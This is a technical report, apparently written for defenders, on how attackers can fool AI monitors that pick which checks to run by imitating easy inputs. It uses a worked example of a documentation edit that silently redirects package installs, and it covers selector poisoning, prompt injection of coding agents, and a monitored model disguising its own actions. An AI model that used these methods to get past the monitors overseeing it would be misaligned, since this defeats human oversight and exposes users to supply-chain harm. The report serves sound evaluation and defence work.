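# Attacks that imitate easy inputs to defeat defences that choose their own checks

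## Background: defences that choose which checks to run

A system that screens inputs for harm usually has more than one check. A check is any test that the system applies to an input or an action to decide whether it is harmful, such as a trained classifier, a probe that reads a model's internal activations, a second language model acting as a guard, or a human reviewer. Some defences run every check on every input, while others use a selector, a component that chooses which checks to run on each input, often based on how each check performed on similar inputs in the past. Selectors save money and time, but attackers can exploit them. If a harmful input resembles inputs that a cheap check handled well, the selector may run only that check.

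Long before today's language models, machine-learning researchers were choosing classifiers case by case, based on how well each performed on similar cases. By 2002, security researchers were describing intruders who imitate normal program behaviour. Both ideas apply to AI monitors that choose which checks to run on each input, since an attacker can imitate an easy input.

### Why a defence does not run everything

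The most obvious reason to run checks selectively is to save money. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an earlier Anthropic system for blocking weapons-related requests added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited where the company could use it. One of their replacements runs a light classifier on every exchange and passes about 10% of traffic to a classifier that costs roughly three times as much. At those ratios, the pair costs about 43% as much as running the expensive classifier on every exchange.

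The delay from an extra check can be a bigger problem than its cost. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) reports results for a ransomware detector with and without a language model as reviewer. The reviewer took part in 31.1% of 12,439 cases. Adding it raised the mean decision time from 111 milliseconds to 6.6 seconds and about doubled the mean cost. One decision in twenty took more than 22 seconds. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.0041. A coding agent that waited 6.6 seconds before each of 200 actions would lose 22 minutes.

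False alarms are also a problem, especially when attacks are rare. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer installation that logs a million audit records a day, about twenty of them from intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. At one in 1,000, about 98% are false, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them. If any single check can raise an alarm, running more checks on every input produces more false alarms.

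Human reviewers already miss more as they tire. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, but that doesn't easily explain the decline within a session. In this report, a weak check is cheap but misses more harmful inputs than a strong check, which is expensive. A tired human reviewer is expensive without being strong, so an evaluator has to measure which checks are weak and which are strong.

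A selector responds to all these pressures by saving the strong check for inputs that seem to need it. In a cascade, the simplest arrangement, the weak check runs first and its score determines whether the strong one follows. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the aim as reserving heavy computation for ambiguous cases. In *StepShield* (2026), a study of monitoring agents step by step, a pattern-matching check settled 74.2% of steps and left the rest to a language-model judge. When the rate of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%, the escalation rate rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. The paper presents this stability as good for the budget, but it might concern a defender, since the judge received few extra cases when misbehaviour was twenty times as common. The pattern-matching check may well have flagged much of that misbehaviour on its own, however.

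Other selectors run before any check and predict which one will suffice. Routers for language models have the same design. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) defines a router as a classifier that outputs 0 if the weak model is good enough for a query and 1 if the query needs the strong one. The same definition fits a monitor that chooses between a weak check and a strong one.

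### A documentation edit, start to finish

Suppose a company has a coding agent that proposes changes to a software repository, and a monitor that inspects each change before it takes effect. The monitor uses a classifier, which scores the text of a change in a fraction of a second, and a slower reviewer, a large model that reads the change against the rest of the repository and reasons about its effects. Both checks ran on every change for the first few months, so the company has a record of past changes with each check's output and the correct answer.

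Suppose a request arrives to reword the installation page. The selector converts it into features (title, files touched, wording, size) and retrieves the most similar past requests, say the nearest twenty. *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (2018) describes the general procedure, which is to define a region around the new case, estimate how well each classifier performs inside it, and choose accordingly. The region, usually the k nearest past inputs, is called the region of competence, and the estimated performance inside it is called local competence. In this example, all twenty neighbours are documentation edits, and the classifier got them all right. The selector therefore treats the request as an easy input, meaning one that it judges a weak check can handle, and sends it to the classifier without running the reviewer.

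Running fewer checks on easy inputs is reasonable, and engineers already do it by hand. *Skipping GitHub Actions jobs without breaking branch protection* (2022) explains that the developers of the build tool Pants stopped running the full test suite on documentation-only changes because no code had changed. There are also many such changes to skip checks on. AI agents wrote 1,478 of the 1,997 documentation pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a merge) in *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026). In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests from five agents and found that projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes, against 66.1% of new features. They caution that reviewers may simply hold documentation to a lower standard. If so, a selector trained on acceptances would overestimate how good the agents are at documentation.

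If all twenty neighbours were harmless, the classifier's perfect score shows only that it raises few false alarms on documentation. The score is no evidence of whether the classifier would catch a harmful documentation edit, because there was none to catch. The choice of neighbours matters just as much. *On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection* (2018) says the drawback of methods that rely on local accuracy is that the algorithm that defines the region limits their performance.

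Now suppose the edit to the installation page also makes the install command fetch its packages from an attacker's server. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested attacks of this kind on coding agents that set up a project by following its documentation. The repository held no malicious code, only altered instructions, and the agents missed redirected package sources almost everywhere. The paper adds that maintainers often merge documentation-only changes automatically, though it did not measure that route. In the example, the harmful edit has the same title, location and tone as twenty harmless ones, so the selector finds the same neighbours, makes the same choice, and skips the one check that might have flagged the unfamiliar server.

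This is mimicry, which means shaping a harmful input so that the features a defence uses match those of harmless or easy inputs, while the input remains harmful. The term comes from intrusion detection. The result in the example is a downgrade, in which the attacker makes the selector choose the weaker option for an input it would otherwise have sent to the stronger one. An upgrade is the reverse, and mostly wastes the defender's money and time.

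An attacker can also use documentation merely as a label. Bagmar and Saraf mention the 2024 compromise of Ultralytics, a widely used Python package, in which the attacker abused a pull request titled "docs: readme". According to *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) from PyPI, which hosts Python packages, the attacker compromised the project's automated build workflows and then its publishing credentials, so the harm did not come through the readme's text. A selector that goes by title will misclassify such a change, but one that goes by file path, as the Pants rule did, will not. Neither helps against a harmful edit that really is documentation, so that variant needs a different repair.

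### Fooling a check, fooling the selector, corrupting the record

A harmful edit can get through this monitor because of three different failures, and the repairs have little in common.

An attacker fools a check when the check runs on a harmful input and passes it. This is usually called evasion, which *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, defines as manipulating input data to evade a trained classifier at test time. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) isolate one form of evasion. They reversed real security fixes to bring back the original vulnerabilities, then submitted the changes to AI code reviewers under fifteen kinds of misleading description, keeping the code change constant. When they screened the attacks against two cheap reviewers, descriptions that claimed prior approval or a bug fix got past most often, and those that called the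 change a refactoring mostly failed. No selector was involved, so the reviewer always received the vulnerable code, and it could still approve the change.

Fooling the selector is different from fooling a check, because the strong check might have caught the input easily if it had run. Shafran and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from the robustness of the underlying models, because the attacker wants to control which models run and may not care what they output. Their own attacks were upgrades, meant to get expensive answers at a low price. They noted that steering an input away from the appropriate model could also help someone evade a harmful-content classifier, but left that for others to test.

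Corrupting the selector's record of past inputs comes earlier than either. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) calls an attack evasion if the attacker can manipulate only test data, and poisoning if the attacker can also manipulate training data. The record is the selector's training data, so corrupting it is poisoning. An attacker might get harmful edits into the record with the label "harmless". An attacker might also manage without false labels, by submitting dozens of honest documentation edits that share an unusual feature, waiting until the classifier has a perfect score on them, and then submitting a harmful edit with the same feature. The record can also decay without an attacker, because once documentation edits stop reaching the reviewer, nobody finds out which ones the classifier got wrong. The obvious way to get fresh answers is a random audit, which runs the strong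 check on an input chosen by chance, whatever the selector decided.

Real cases mix these. One misleading description may pull the selector towards the weak check and also make that check less likely to flag the input. Running every check on the input that got through can separate the two effects afterwards. If the reviewer misses it too, the selector made no difference and the company needs a better reviewer. If the reviewer catches it, the selector's choice decided the outcome, and the next step is to examine whether the selector's record was accurate. Evaluators make the same comparison across many cases with an oracle, an ideal selector that picks the best option for each case in hindsight.

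### When the attack pays

The attacker gains only if three things hold at once: the input is still harmful after the disguise, it reaches the weak check alone, and the weak check misses it. As a probability:

P(success) = P(still harmful) × P(weak check alone, given still harmful) × P(missed, given both)

Disguising an attack often makes it less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss for two attacks that split up a request and garbled the model's output to get past classifiers. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions without the disguise, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, since the gap between the two attacks suggests that people can find disguises that reduce performance less. Malware authors face a similar constraint, because altered code must still do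 its job. The documentation edit is worrying because it avoids this constraint. Its harm consists of a line in an installation page, so the attacker loses nothing by making it look like documentation.

The word "alone" in the second condition is meant strictly. The attack fails if a random audit happens to pick the edit, if a colleague reads the page before it goes live, or if an install-time test checks where packages come from.

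The third condition depends on the classifier's miss rate for edits that reach it alone, which can be higher than its miss rate for harmful edits in general. Suppose 80% of disguised edits stay harmful, half of those reach the classifier alone, and the classifier misses 10% of harmful edits in general. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 4% of disguised edits stay harmful and get through. But the edits that reach the classifier alone look most like ordinary documentation, and the classifier reads much the same text as the selector. If it misses 30% of that group, 12% get through. In a cascade, the selector and the weak check overlap completely, because a low score from the weak check keeps the strong one from running.

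### Who might attempt it

How much an attacker knows matters as much as who the attacker is. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it is tested against. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) argues that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the detector works and can approximate its database of normal behaviour by looking at similar machines elsewhere. The second assumption is also reasonable here, because an attacker can guess that documentation edits have been easy in the past without seeing the company's private records. For routers, Shafran and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the algorithm and its parameters from one who knows only some other router and hopes that what works on it will transfer.

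An outside user of an AI service writes the whole request, can try many versions, and sees which ones the service refuses. They probably know only what the provider has published. They have little control over the record, but if the provider adds users' requests to it, anyone with enough accounts has some.

A third party who plants text has a harder task. This attacker writes a web page, an issue or a readme that the agent will read later, and usually has to work through the agent, whose resulting action the monitor then judges. The attacker benefits from readers' trust. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) observes that people see readme files as authoritative project documentation, even though an adversary may have written them. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments on the code-hosting site GitHub for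 hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the maintainers' own agents, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, which means the attacker had read the project's configuration first. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, one small, fast model obeyed 19% of them. Their count leaves out text in plain view, which would include a harmful installation line. The rarity of these attacks is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that a company's own records may contain no example of the attack it most needs to recognise.

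The monitored model itself could be the attacker best placed to imitate easy inputs. It writes every action that the monitor sees, chooses how to describe and divide its work, and over time generates most of the record from which the selector learns. It may have read the monitor's documentation, and it can learn what the monitor blocks if the system returns a reason for each refusal, as Anthropic's coding monitor does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes of dangerous actions: a misaligned model (one pursuing a goal of its own), planted instructions, overeagerness and honest mistakes. The last two involve no disguise, but they can still produce a harmful edit that happens to look like routine documentation. A selector will choose lighter checks for that edit just as readily as for a disguised one, so the system is somewhat exposed even when nobody is attacking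 it.

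## How a selector estimates competence from similar past inputs

The selector in the documentation example uses a method from dynamic ensemble selection, a branch of machine learning that studies how to choose among several trained classifiers for each new input. Researchers in the field assume that each classifier is an expert on some kinds of input and that none is best on all of them. Woźniak (2014) traces the idea to 1979, when Dasarathy and Sheela combined a linear classifier with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by looking up the most similar stored examples. They identified the region where the two disagreed and used the nearest-neighbour classifier only there, which significantly reduced the computation the system needed.

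Most later work has aimed at accuracy instead. *Dynamic Classifier Selection*, a tutorial by Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti, uses a toy problem to show how selection can improve accuracy. Two simple classifiers are each right on only half the inputs, but on every input one of them is right, so an oracle that always picked the right one would score 100%. A real selector has to choose before the correct answer is known, so it uses past inputs to estimate which classifier to trust.

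### Finding the neighbours

As in the documentation example, the selector defines the region of competence, scores each classifier inside it, and selects one or more. To find the region, it usually measures the distance from the new input's features to those of every past input in the record and keeps the k nearest. Researchers usually set k to 7 because that value did best in earlier comparisons.

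A selector can also define the region by sorting the record into clusters beforehand and scoring each classifier once per cluster, as the tutorial by Cruz and colleagues describes. This is faster but sensitive to the number of clusters. Another method compares inputs by the classifiers' outputs, so that two inputs are similar if the whole pool gives them similar outputs. An attacker would find this similarity harder to imitate, because the disguised input would have to produce the right output from the strong check too. But the strong check has to run before the selector can make the comparison, so a monitor that worked this way would save nothing by skipping it afterwards.

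### Scoring and selecting

The simplest score is overall local accuracy (OLA), the share of neighbours that classifier c got right:

OLA(c) = (neighbours that c classified correctly) / k

The selector then uses the classifier with the highest score. If classifiers tie, it uses the one listed first, according to *Overall Local Accuracy (OLA)* in the documentation for DESlib, an open-source Python library of these methods. Ties are common when k is 7, and an engineer building a monitor may well start the list with the check that needs the least compute.

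Local class accuracy (LCA) uses only part of the neighbourhood. Let w be the label that c gives to the new input. With plain labels in place of probabilities, the formula in DESlib's *Local Class Accuracy (LCA)* becomes:

LCA(c) = (neighbours that c labelled w and that really are w) / (neighbours that c labelled w)

In DESlib's version of local class accuracy (LCA), if a check passes the new input as harmless, its score is the share of its nearby "harmless" verdicts that were correct. *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance* (2022) instead divides by the number of neighbours that are truly harmless, so the score is the share of harmless neighbours that the check passed. With this second definition, a check that passes everything gets a perfect score however many harmful neighbours it let through, whereas each of those misses lowers its score in DESlib. Anyone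 reviewing a selector that uses LCA should read the code to find out which definition it uses.

Oliveira, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2018), in *K-Nearest Oracles Borderline Dynamic Classifier Ensemble Selection*, describe two rules that can select several classifiers at once. KNORA-Eliminate (the name is short for k-nearest oracles) keeps only classifiers with a perfect local record:

selected = every c that classified all neighbours in the region correctly

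If no classifier qualifies, the rule drops the farthest neighbour and tries again. KNORA-Union keeps every classifier that got at least one neighbour right, and weights its vote:

votes(c) = number of neighbours that c classified correctly

KNORA-Eliminate can run out of neighbours without finding a qualified classifier, and the published versions differ on what to do next. Oliveira and colleagues use the classifiers with the best accuracy in the original region, while *The choice of scaling technique matters for classification performance* describes using the whole pool. A monitor should use the whole pool, because it should not skip checks on an input that resembles cases every check got wrong.

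A looser rule, DES-Performance, keeps every classifier that does better than random guessing. *Dynamic Ensemble Learning for Credit Scoring* (2020) gives the criterion as OLA(c) − 1/L, where L is the number of possible labels, and selects classifiers for which it is positive. With two labels, harmful and harmless, a classifier needs more than 50% accuracy on the neighbours, so a check that passes everything is selected whenever most of the neighbours are harmless.

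### META-DES, a selector that learns what competence looks like

The rules above fix in advance what counts as competence. *META-DES* (Cruz, Sabourin and colleagues, 2015) instead trains a second classifier to judge competence. For each past input and each member of the pool, it computes features and records whether that member got the input right. A neural network with ten hidden units then learns to predict "competent" or "incompetent" from the features. For a new input, the members that the network predicts to be competent decide by majority vote.

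The features form five sets. With K = 7 neighbours and K_p = 5 similar output patterns, the list has 2K + K_p + 2 = 21 values:

| Set | What it holds for one classifier | Values |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | Whether it classified each neighbour correctly | 7 |
| f2 | The probability it gave to each neighbour's label | 7 |
| f3 | Its overall local accuracy | 1 |
| f4 | Whether it was correct on the past inputs that drew the most similar outputs from the whole pool | 5 |
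| f5 | Its confidence on the new input, measured as distance from its decision boundary | 1 |

Cruz and colleagues trained the network only on inputs for which consensus in the pool fell below 70%, because the choice of classifier matters most when the classifiers disagree. The method suits small sets of past inputs because each input yields one training example per classifier, so 200 inputs and 100 classifiers can supply up to 20,000 examples.

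Fifteen of the 21 values come from the region of competence, so an attacker who controls which neighbours the selector finds also controls most of the network's input. The f4 values depend less on the neighbourhood, but computing them requires running every check on the new input, including the expensive reviewer. A monitor built to save money would have to drop f4 or compute it from the cheap checks alone. LCA has the same problem, because its score depends on the label each check gives the new input.

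### Seven neighbours and three checks

Suppose the company in the documentation example adds a guard model, which costs more than the classifier and less than the reviewer. Someone submits a harmful edit to the installation page without disguising it. Three of its seven nearest neighbours are past edits that turned out to be harmful. The table lists the neighbours from nearest to farthest:

| Neighbour | Correct answer | Classifier | Guard | Reviewer |
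|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | harmful | pass | flag | flag |
| 3 | harmless | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 | harmful | pass | flag | flag |
| 5 | harmless | pass | flag | pass |
| 6 | harmful | pass | pass | flag |
| 7 | harmless | pass | pass | flag |
| Number correct | | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the classifier would pass the new edit and the guard and the reviewer would both flag it. OLA selects the reviewer, which was right on six of the seven neighbours. LCA by verdict also selects the reviewer, because three of the reviewer's four flags were correct, compared with two of the guard's three flags and four of the classifier's seven passes. No check was right on all seven neighbours, so KNORA-Eliminate drops neighbour 7 and selects the reviewer, which was right on the other six. KNORA-Union runs all three checks and flags the edit by 11 votes to 4.

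Now the attacker rewrites the edit's title and wording to resemble ordinary documentation changes. The malicious line stays, and the guard and the reviewer would still flag it. Three harmless edits that every check passed replace neighbours 2, 4 and 6 in the region. The classifier now scores 7 out of 7, while the guard and the reviewer score 6 each because each raised one false alarm on a neighbour that stayed.

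| Rule | Before | After three neighbours change |
|---|---|---|
| OLA | reviewer | classifier |
| LCA by verdict | reviewer | classifier |
| LCA by true label | tie between classifier and reviewer | classifier (no harmful neighbours to score the others on) |
| KNORA-Eliminate | reviewer | classifier |
| KNORA-Union | all three, with 4, 5 and 6 votes | all three, with 7, 6 and 6 votes |
| DES-Performance | all three | all three |
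| Cheapest check with OLA of at least 85% | reviewer | classifier |

The table has no row for META-DES because its choice depends on its training. In the new region, though, the classifier's seven f1 values and its f3 value are all 1, the maximum.

The classifier has not improved. It passed every neighbour in both regions, and the selector picks it in the second because that region has no harmful neighbours for it to miss. KNORA-Union still flags the edit, by 12 votes to 7, because it still runs the reviewer, but it therefore saves no money. Even under KNORA-Union, the classifier's share of the votes rises from 27% to 37%, so the verdict could change in a pool with several weak checks and one strong one.

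### The cheapest adequate check

The last row of the table is a monitor's rule and not one of the classical ones. Researchers in dynamic ensemble selection look for the most accurate classifier or group, typically from a pool of 100 small linear classifiers that cost almost nothing to run. A monitor's selector looks for the cheapest check that is good enough:

choose the c with the lowest cost among those with competence(c) ≥ threshold

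The monitor's rule makes the attacker's task easier because the weak check only has to reach the threshold, even if the reviewer has a perfect record. Under OLA, the weak check has to outscore the strong ones, which it did in the example only because the guard and the reviewer had each raised a false alarm on a nearby input.

The online local pool method comes closer to how a monitor works, because it does extra work only in difficult regions. *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* (2018) first gives every past input a hardness score, which is the share of its nearest neighbours that carry a different label. If all of a new input's neighbours have zero hardness, the region counts as easy and the input gets their majority label. If any neighbour has a higher score, the method builds new classifiers for that input. It draws boundaries through the neighbourhood until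 every neighbour has at least one classifier that gets it right, keeps the locally best classifier, widens the neighbourhood by two inputs and repeats. The kept classifiers then vote. In the paper's example, seven classifiers chose the correct label by five votes to two.

Across 20 datasets, the best configuration averaged 80.0% accuracy when it used OLA to pick the local classifiers, compared with 77.3% for OLA with an ordinary pool of 100 classifiers. The gain came from easier inputs. The ordinary pool did better on the hardest ones, and that matters more to a defender than average accuracy.

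A disguised input would take the easy branch. If all the neighbours are harmless and have zero hardness, the method labels the new input harmless without any classifier examining it. DESlib has a similar shortcut, off by default, that copies the neighbours' majority label when the region's hardness is below 0.3. A monitor that accepts any input resembling past harmless cases without further checks has the same design.

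### When selection beats copying the neighbours

Since the selector has already found the nearest neighbours, it could copy their majority label and ignore the classifiers. *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* compares that alternative with 18 selection methods on 30 datasets, with k set to 7 throughout. Copying had an average accuracy of 77.4%, compared with 79.6% for LCA, 79.9% for OLA, 80.4% for KNORA-Eliminate, 81.7% for KNORA-Union and 83.2% for META-DES. Only one of the 18 methods did worse than copying, by less than 0.1 percentage points. The ranking varies between problems. In the original META-DES experiments by Cruz and colleagues, OLA scored 98.7% on an artificial dataset, while META-DES scored 93.2%.

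The advantage of selection methods over copying the neighbours' majority label comes almost entirely from hard inputs. Below a hardness of 0.4, copying did best. At about 0.7, where five of the seven neighbours carry the wrong label for the new input, copying was right about 5% of the time and the best selection methods were right more than half the time. Copying fails on these inputs mostly because a majority vote among mostly wrong labels is wrong. A selector can still get such an input right if the pool contains a classifier whose decision boundary runs through the neighbourhood and the selector picks it.

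Simpler selectors manage this less often. *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* reports that OLA and LCA misclassified most inputs with hardness above 0.5. The inputs OLA classified correctly had an average hardness of 0.14, while those it misclassified averaged 0.47.

A harmful edit with seven harmless neighbours has a hardness of 1, the maximum. The selector can't calculate this because it doesn't have the edit's true label. It has only the neighbours, which are all harmless past inputs that look easy. The successes of dynamic selection on hard inputs give a defender little reassurance here, because they depend on mixed neighbourhoods, where a classifier's local score shows whether it can tell the two classes apart.

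### Noisy and one-sided neighbourhoods

Researchers have known for years that a selector chooses badly when it relies on a bad neighbourhood. Cruz, Cavalcanti and Ren (2011), in *A Method For Dynamic Ensemble Selection Based on a Filter*, compared KNORA-Eliminate with plain nearest-neighbour labelling on nine datasets. The two methods scored within about two percentage points of each other on six of them. On one of those six, Pima, KNORA-Eliminate scored 73.2% and nearest-neighbour labelling scored 73.1%, while an oracle using the same pool would have scored 95.1%. Cruz and colleagues conclude that the neighbourhood limits the selector. The other three datasets fit this conclusion less well, since KNORA-Eliminate did much worse than nearest neighbours on two and clearly better on one.

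They explain this with the example of a mislabelled past input near the new one. A classifier that agrees with the wrong label has probably overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of its training data. It still gets the highest local score, so the selector chooses it over a sounder classifier.

A weak classifier can also look competent by luck, without any labelling errors. A classifier that is right 70% of the time has about an 8% chance of classifying all seven neighbours correctly. If errors were independent, about eight classifiers in a pool of 100 would do so. A monitor with three checks has fewer chances to pick a lucky one, but seven correct answers are still weak evidence of competence.

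Cruz and colleagues removed noise by deleting every past input whose label differed from that of most of its neighbours. They also changed the distance measure so that inputs close to the other class counted as farther away. The best version raised accuracy on Pima to 76.0%, and the improvement was statistically significant on five of the nine datasets. *Prototype selection for dynamic classifier and ensemble selection* reports that a similar combination improved accuracy in tests of ten selection methods on 30 problems.

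A monitor should not use this repair unchanged. Suppose a harmful documentation edit got through, and someone later found it and corrected its label. The filter would treat this single harmful entry among harmless ones as a labelling error and delete it, removing the only evidence that documentation edits can be harmful. Even if the entry survived, the modified distance would make it less likely to appear among a new edit's neighbours.

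Neighbourhoods with few harmful cases make accuracy a poor measure of competence, even when every label is correct. The tutorial by Cruz and colleagues shows two classifiers that are each right on 80% of the neighbours, although one separates the two classes and the other gives every neighbour the same label. When a neighbourhood contains both classes, the tutorial's remedy is to discard any classifier that cannot correctly label at least one pair of neighbours from different classes, and only then score the rest.

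KNORA-Eliminate can by itself reduce a neighbourhood containing both classes to one containing a single class. Oliveira and colleagues give an example with five neighbours in which no classifier is right on all of them. The rule drops the three farthest neighbours one at a time, and the third is the last one that shares the new input's true class. A classifier that gives everything the two remaining neighbours' label then qualifies, and it gets the new input wrong. Their revised rule for imbalanced data always keeps at least one neighbour from the rarer class if the original neighbourhood had one.

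For a monitor, the rarer class is the harmful one, so these repairs work only when there is a harmful neighbour. The attacker's disguise removes the harmful neighbours. In the three-check example, discarding checks that can't correctly label a mixed pair would remove the classifier from the first neighbourhood, since it passed everything. But the second neighbourhood contains no harmful edit and therefore no mixed pair, so the selector keeps the classifier and chooses it.

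### The assumption that an attacker breaks

All these rules assume that the new input came from the same process as its neighbours. If it did, a check's results on the neighbours are a fair but small sample of how the check will do on the new input. Cruz and colleagues warn in the META-DES paper that any difference in distribution between the reference data and the test data may hurt performance.

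*On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection* illustrates how much a learned selector depends on familiar data. In its experiments, a selector trained on one classification problem and used on another did worse on all eleven problems tested. On a two-class sonar dataset, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 53.1%, barely better than guessing. The drop is larger than ordinary drift would cause, because the selector was trained on a different problem. But nobody had chosen the test inputs to mislead the selector, whereas an attacker chooses an input because its neighbours are misleading.

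A short formula shows what goes wrong. For inputs in one region, let h be the share that are harmful, s the share of harmless inputs that a check passes, and r the share of harmful inputs that it catches. Then:

local accuracy = (1 − h) × s + h × r

Suppose one documentation edit in a thousand is harmful. A classifier that passes every edit accepts all the harmless ones (s = 1) and catches none of the harmful ones (r = 0), so its local accuracy is 99.9%. If an attacker submits only harmful edits, h is 1 and the classifier's accuracy on them equals r, which is zero. Choosing this classifier is a mistake even if every label in the record is correct and the selector's arithmetic is sound, because local accuracy depends almost entirely on s, while the outcome of the attack depends on r.

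When all seven neighbours are harmless, the estimate does not depend on r. If one edit in a thousand is harmful, fewer than 1% of seven-neighbour regions drawn at random would contain a harmful case. A larger k would bring in more harmful cases, but they would be farther away and so resemble the new edit less. Scoring harmful neighbours separately at least shows when this evidence is missing, since a region without any gives no estimate of r. A handful of harmful neighbours is still weak evidence, because a check that caught seven out of seven could, at the 95% confidence level, have a true catch rate as low as 65%.

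## Finding the selectors in an AI monitoring system

A mistaken estimate of competence helps an attacker only if some part of the system uses it to run fewer checks. Engineers rarely call that part a selector. In the code it may be a threshold, a topic filter, a cache or an exemption for one product, and different teams may have written each one. An evaluator therefore needs to list every point where the system can skip checks, and then ask which ones an attacker could exploit.

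### Working backwards from the strongest check

The evaluator can most easily start by listing every condition that must be met for the strongest check to run. Architecture diagrams usually show the intended conditions. The code and the logs also show accidental ones, such as a timeout that lets an action through when the reviewer is slow.

For each condition, the evaluator writes down:

1. What the system decides there. It may skip a check, use a cheaper one, shorten the text that the check reads, or let the action go ahead while the check is still running.
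2. Which features the decision depends on, as the code computes them.
3. Who can influence each feature: the user, the author of a file or web page that the agent reads, the monitored model, or only the defender's own staff.
4. What still runs if the answer is "easy", and whether it can block the action or only record it.

Checking the list against the logs then shows whether any selectors are missing. Suppose the company with the coding agent ran its reviewer on 1,500 of last month's 10,000 changes. The similarity selector sent 8,100 to the classifier alone, and an exemption for automated dependency updates covered another 250. That leaves 150 changes that skipped the reviewer for no listed reason. If timeouts were the cause, the company has a selector that nobody designed, which chooses changes mainly by how long they take to review.

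### Three designs

The system in the documentation example selects the check by looking up similar past cases. A difficulty classifier replaces that lookup with a model trained to recognise which inputs need the strong check. In a cascade, the weak check's score determines which inputs go to the strong check.

Not all of these designs estimate local competence, though they can look alike in a diagram. The quickest way to tell which ones do is to find out what the builders trained or tuned the selector to predict. If it predicts whether the weak check gets a case right, it estimates competence. If it predicts whether the input is harmful, it estimates harm, and a low score justifies skipping the strong check only if the score is reliable for that kind of input. Some selectors predict only the topic, so they estimate neither competence nor harm.

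Because of this difference, an evaluator examining a competence estimate should look for a lack of harmful cases near the input, while one examining a cascade should look for the kinds of attack that the first check misses.

### Learning which inputs need the large guard

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a selector that estimates competence directly in *SafeRoute*. It chooses between two guard models from Meta, with roughly 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which classify prompts and responses as safe or harmful. They ran both guards on labelled examples and marked each example 1 if the small guard was wrong and the large one was right, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a three-layer neural network to predict this mark from the small guard's final-layer activations at the last token. If the predicted probability of a 1 is above 0.5, the large guard decides; otherwise, the small guard's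 verdict stands.

On one test set, WildGuardMix, an oracle would need the large guard for only 5.27% of examples and would reach an F1 score of 0.815, compared with 0.670 for the small guard alone and 0.709 for the large one. The trained router sent 19.7% of examples to the large guard, and its choices scored an average F1 of 0.505 across six benchmarks when compared with the ideal choices. A simpler rule, which escalated whenever the small guard was unsure, scored 0.346 on the same measure. The small guard's uncertainty suggests that it may be wrong, but doesn't indicate whether the large guard would be right.

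The router's training label treats false alarms and missed attacks as the same kind of mistake, but the difference matters to a defender. On the WildGuardMix responses, the small guard flagged 66.3% of the harmful ones and the large guard flagged 62.1%. The large guard had the better F1 score only because it raised fewer false alarms. Routing between the two caught 64.5%, slightly less than the small guard alone. The large guard was therefore not a strong check in this report's sense on that data, despite its size.

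The result was much better with a different large guard, Granite Guardian. The small guard caught 69.0% of harmful prompts from the same collection, Granite caught 92.2% and the router caught 87.0%. The router took about half as long as running Granite on everything. An evaluator can't tell from an F1 score alone which of these two situations a system is in, and should ask for each check's catch rate.

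The router reads the same internal state that the small guard uses to reach its verdict, so an input that looks ordinary to the guard may well look easy to the router too. Lee and colleagues tried features from a separate text encoder, but the router overfitted severely. Adding the large guard's internal state improved accuracy but made the system slower than running the large guard on every input. As with the f4 values in META-DES, the features that would best reveal the small guard's blind spots take too much computation for a lightweight selector to use.

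Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a router can lose compared with an oracle:

R(router) ≤ R(oracle) + M × √P(wrong choice)

R is the average loss, a measure of how wrong the final verdicts are, and M is the typical size (root mean square) of the difference between the two guards' losses. If the router chooses wrongly on 1% of traffic, the square root is 0.1, so the router's average loss exceeds the oracle's by at most a tenth of M. But this bound can be small on ordinary traffic even if the router fails completely on inputs an attacker chooses, because the probability of a wrong choice depends on the distribution of inputs. An attacker who submits only inputs that the router gets wrong raises that probability to 1, and the router's average loss can then exceed the oracle's by as much as M. The value of M would also change, because it depends on the same distribution.

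An error in the original *SafeRoute* implementation shows why the inventory should record features as the code computes them. A formatting mistake made the small guard process prompt-only training examples differently from prompt-only test examples. About 70% of the training set was prompt-only, so the router had learned mostly from features that it would never receive in use. Lee and colleagues reran everything after someone reported the error. The current results are the corrected ones, and the main conclusions held.

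### Choosing checks from memory

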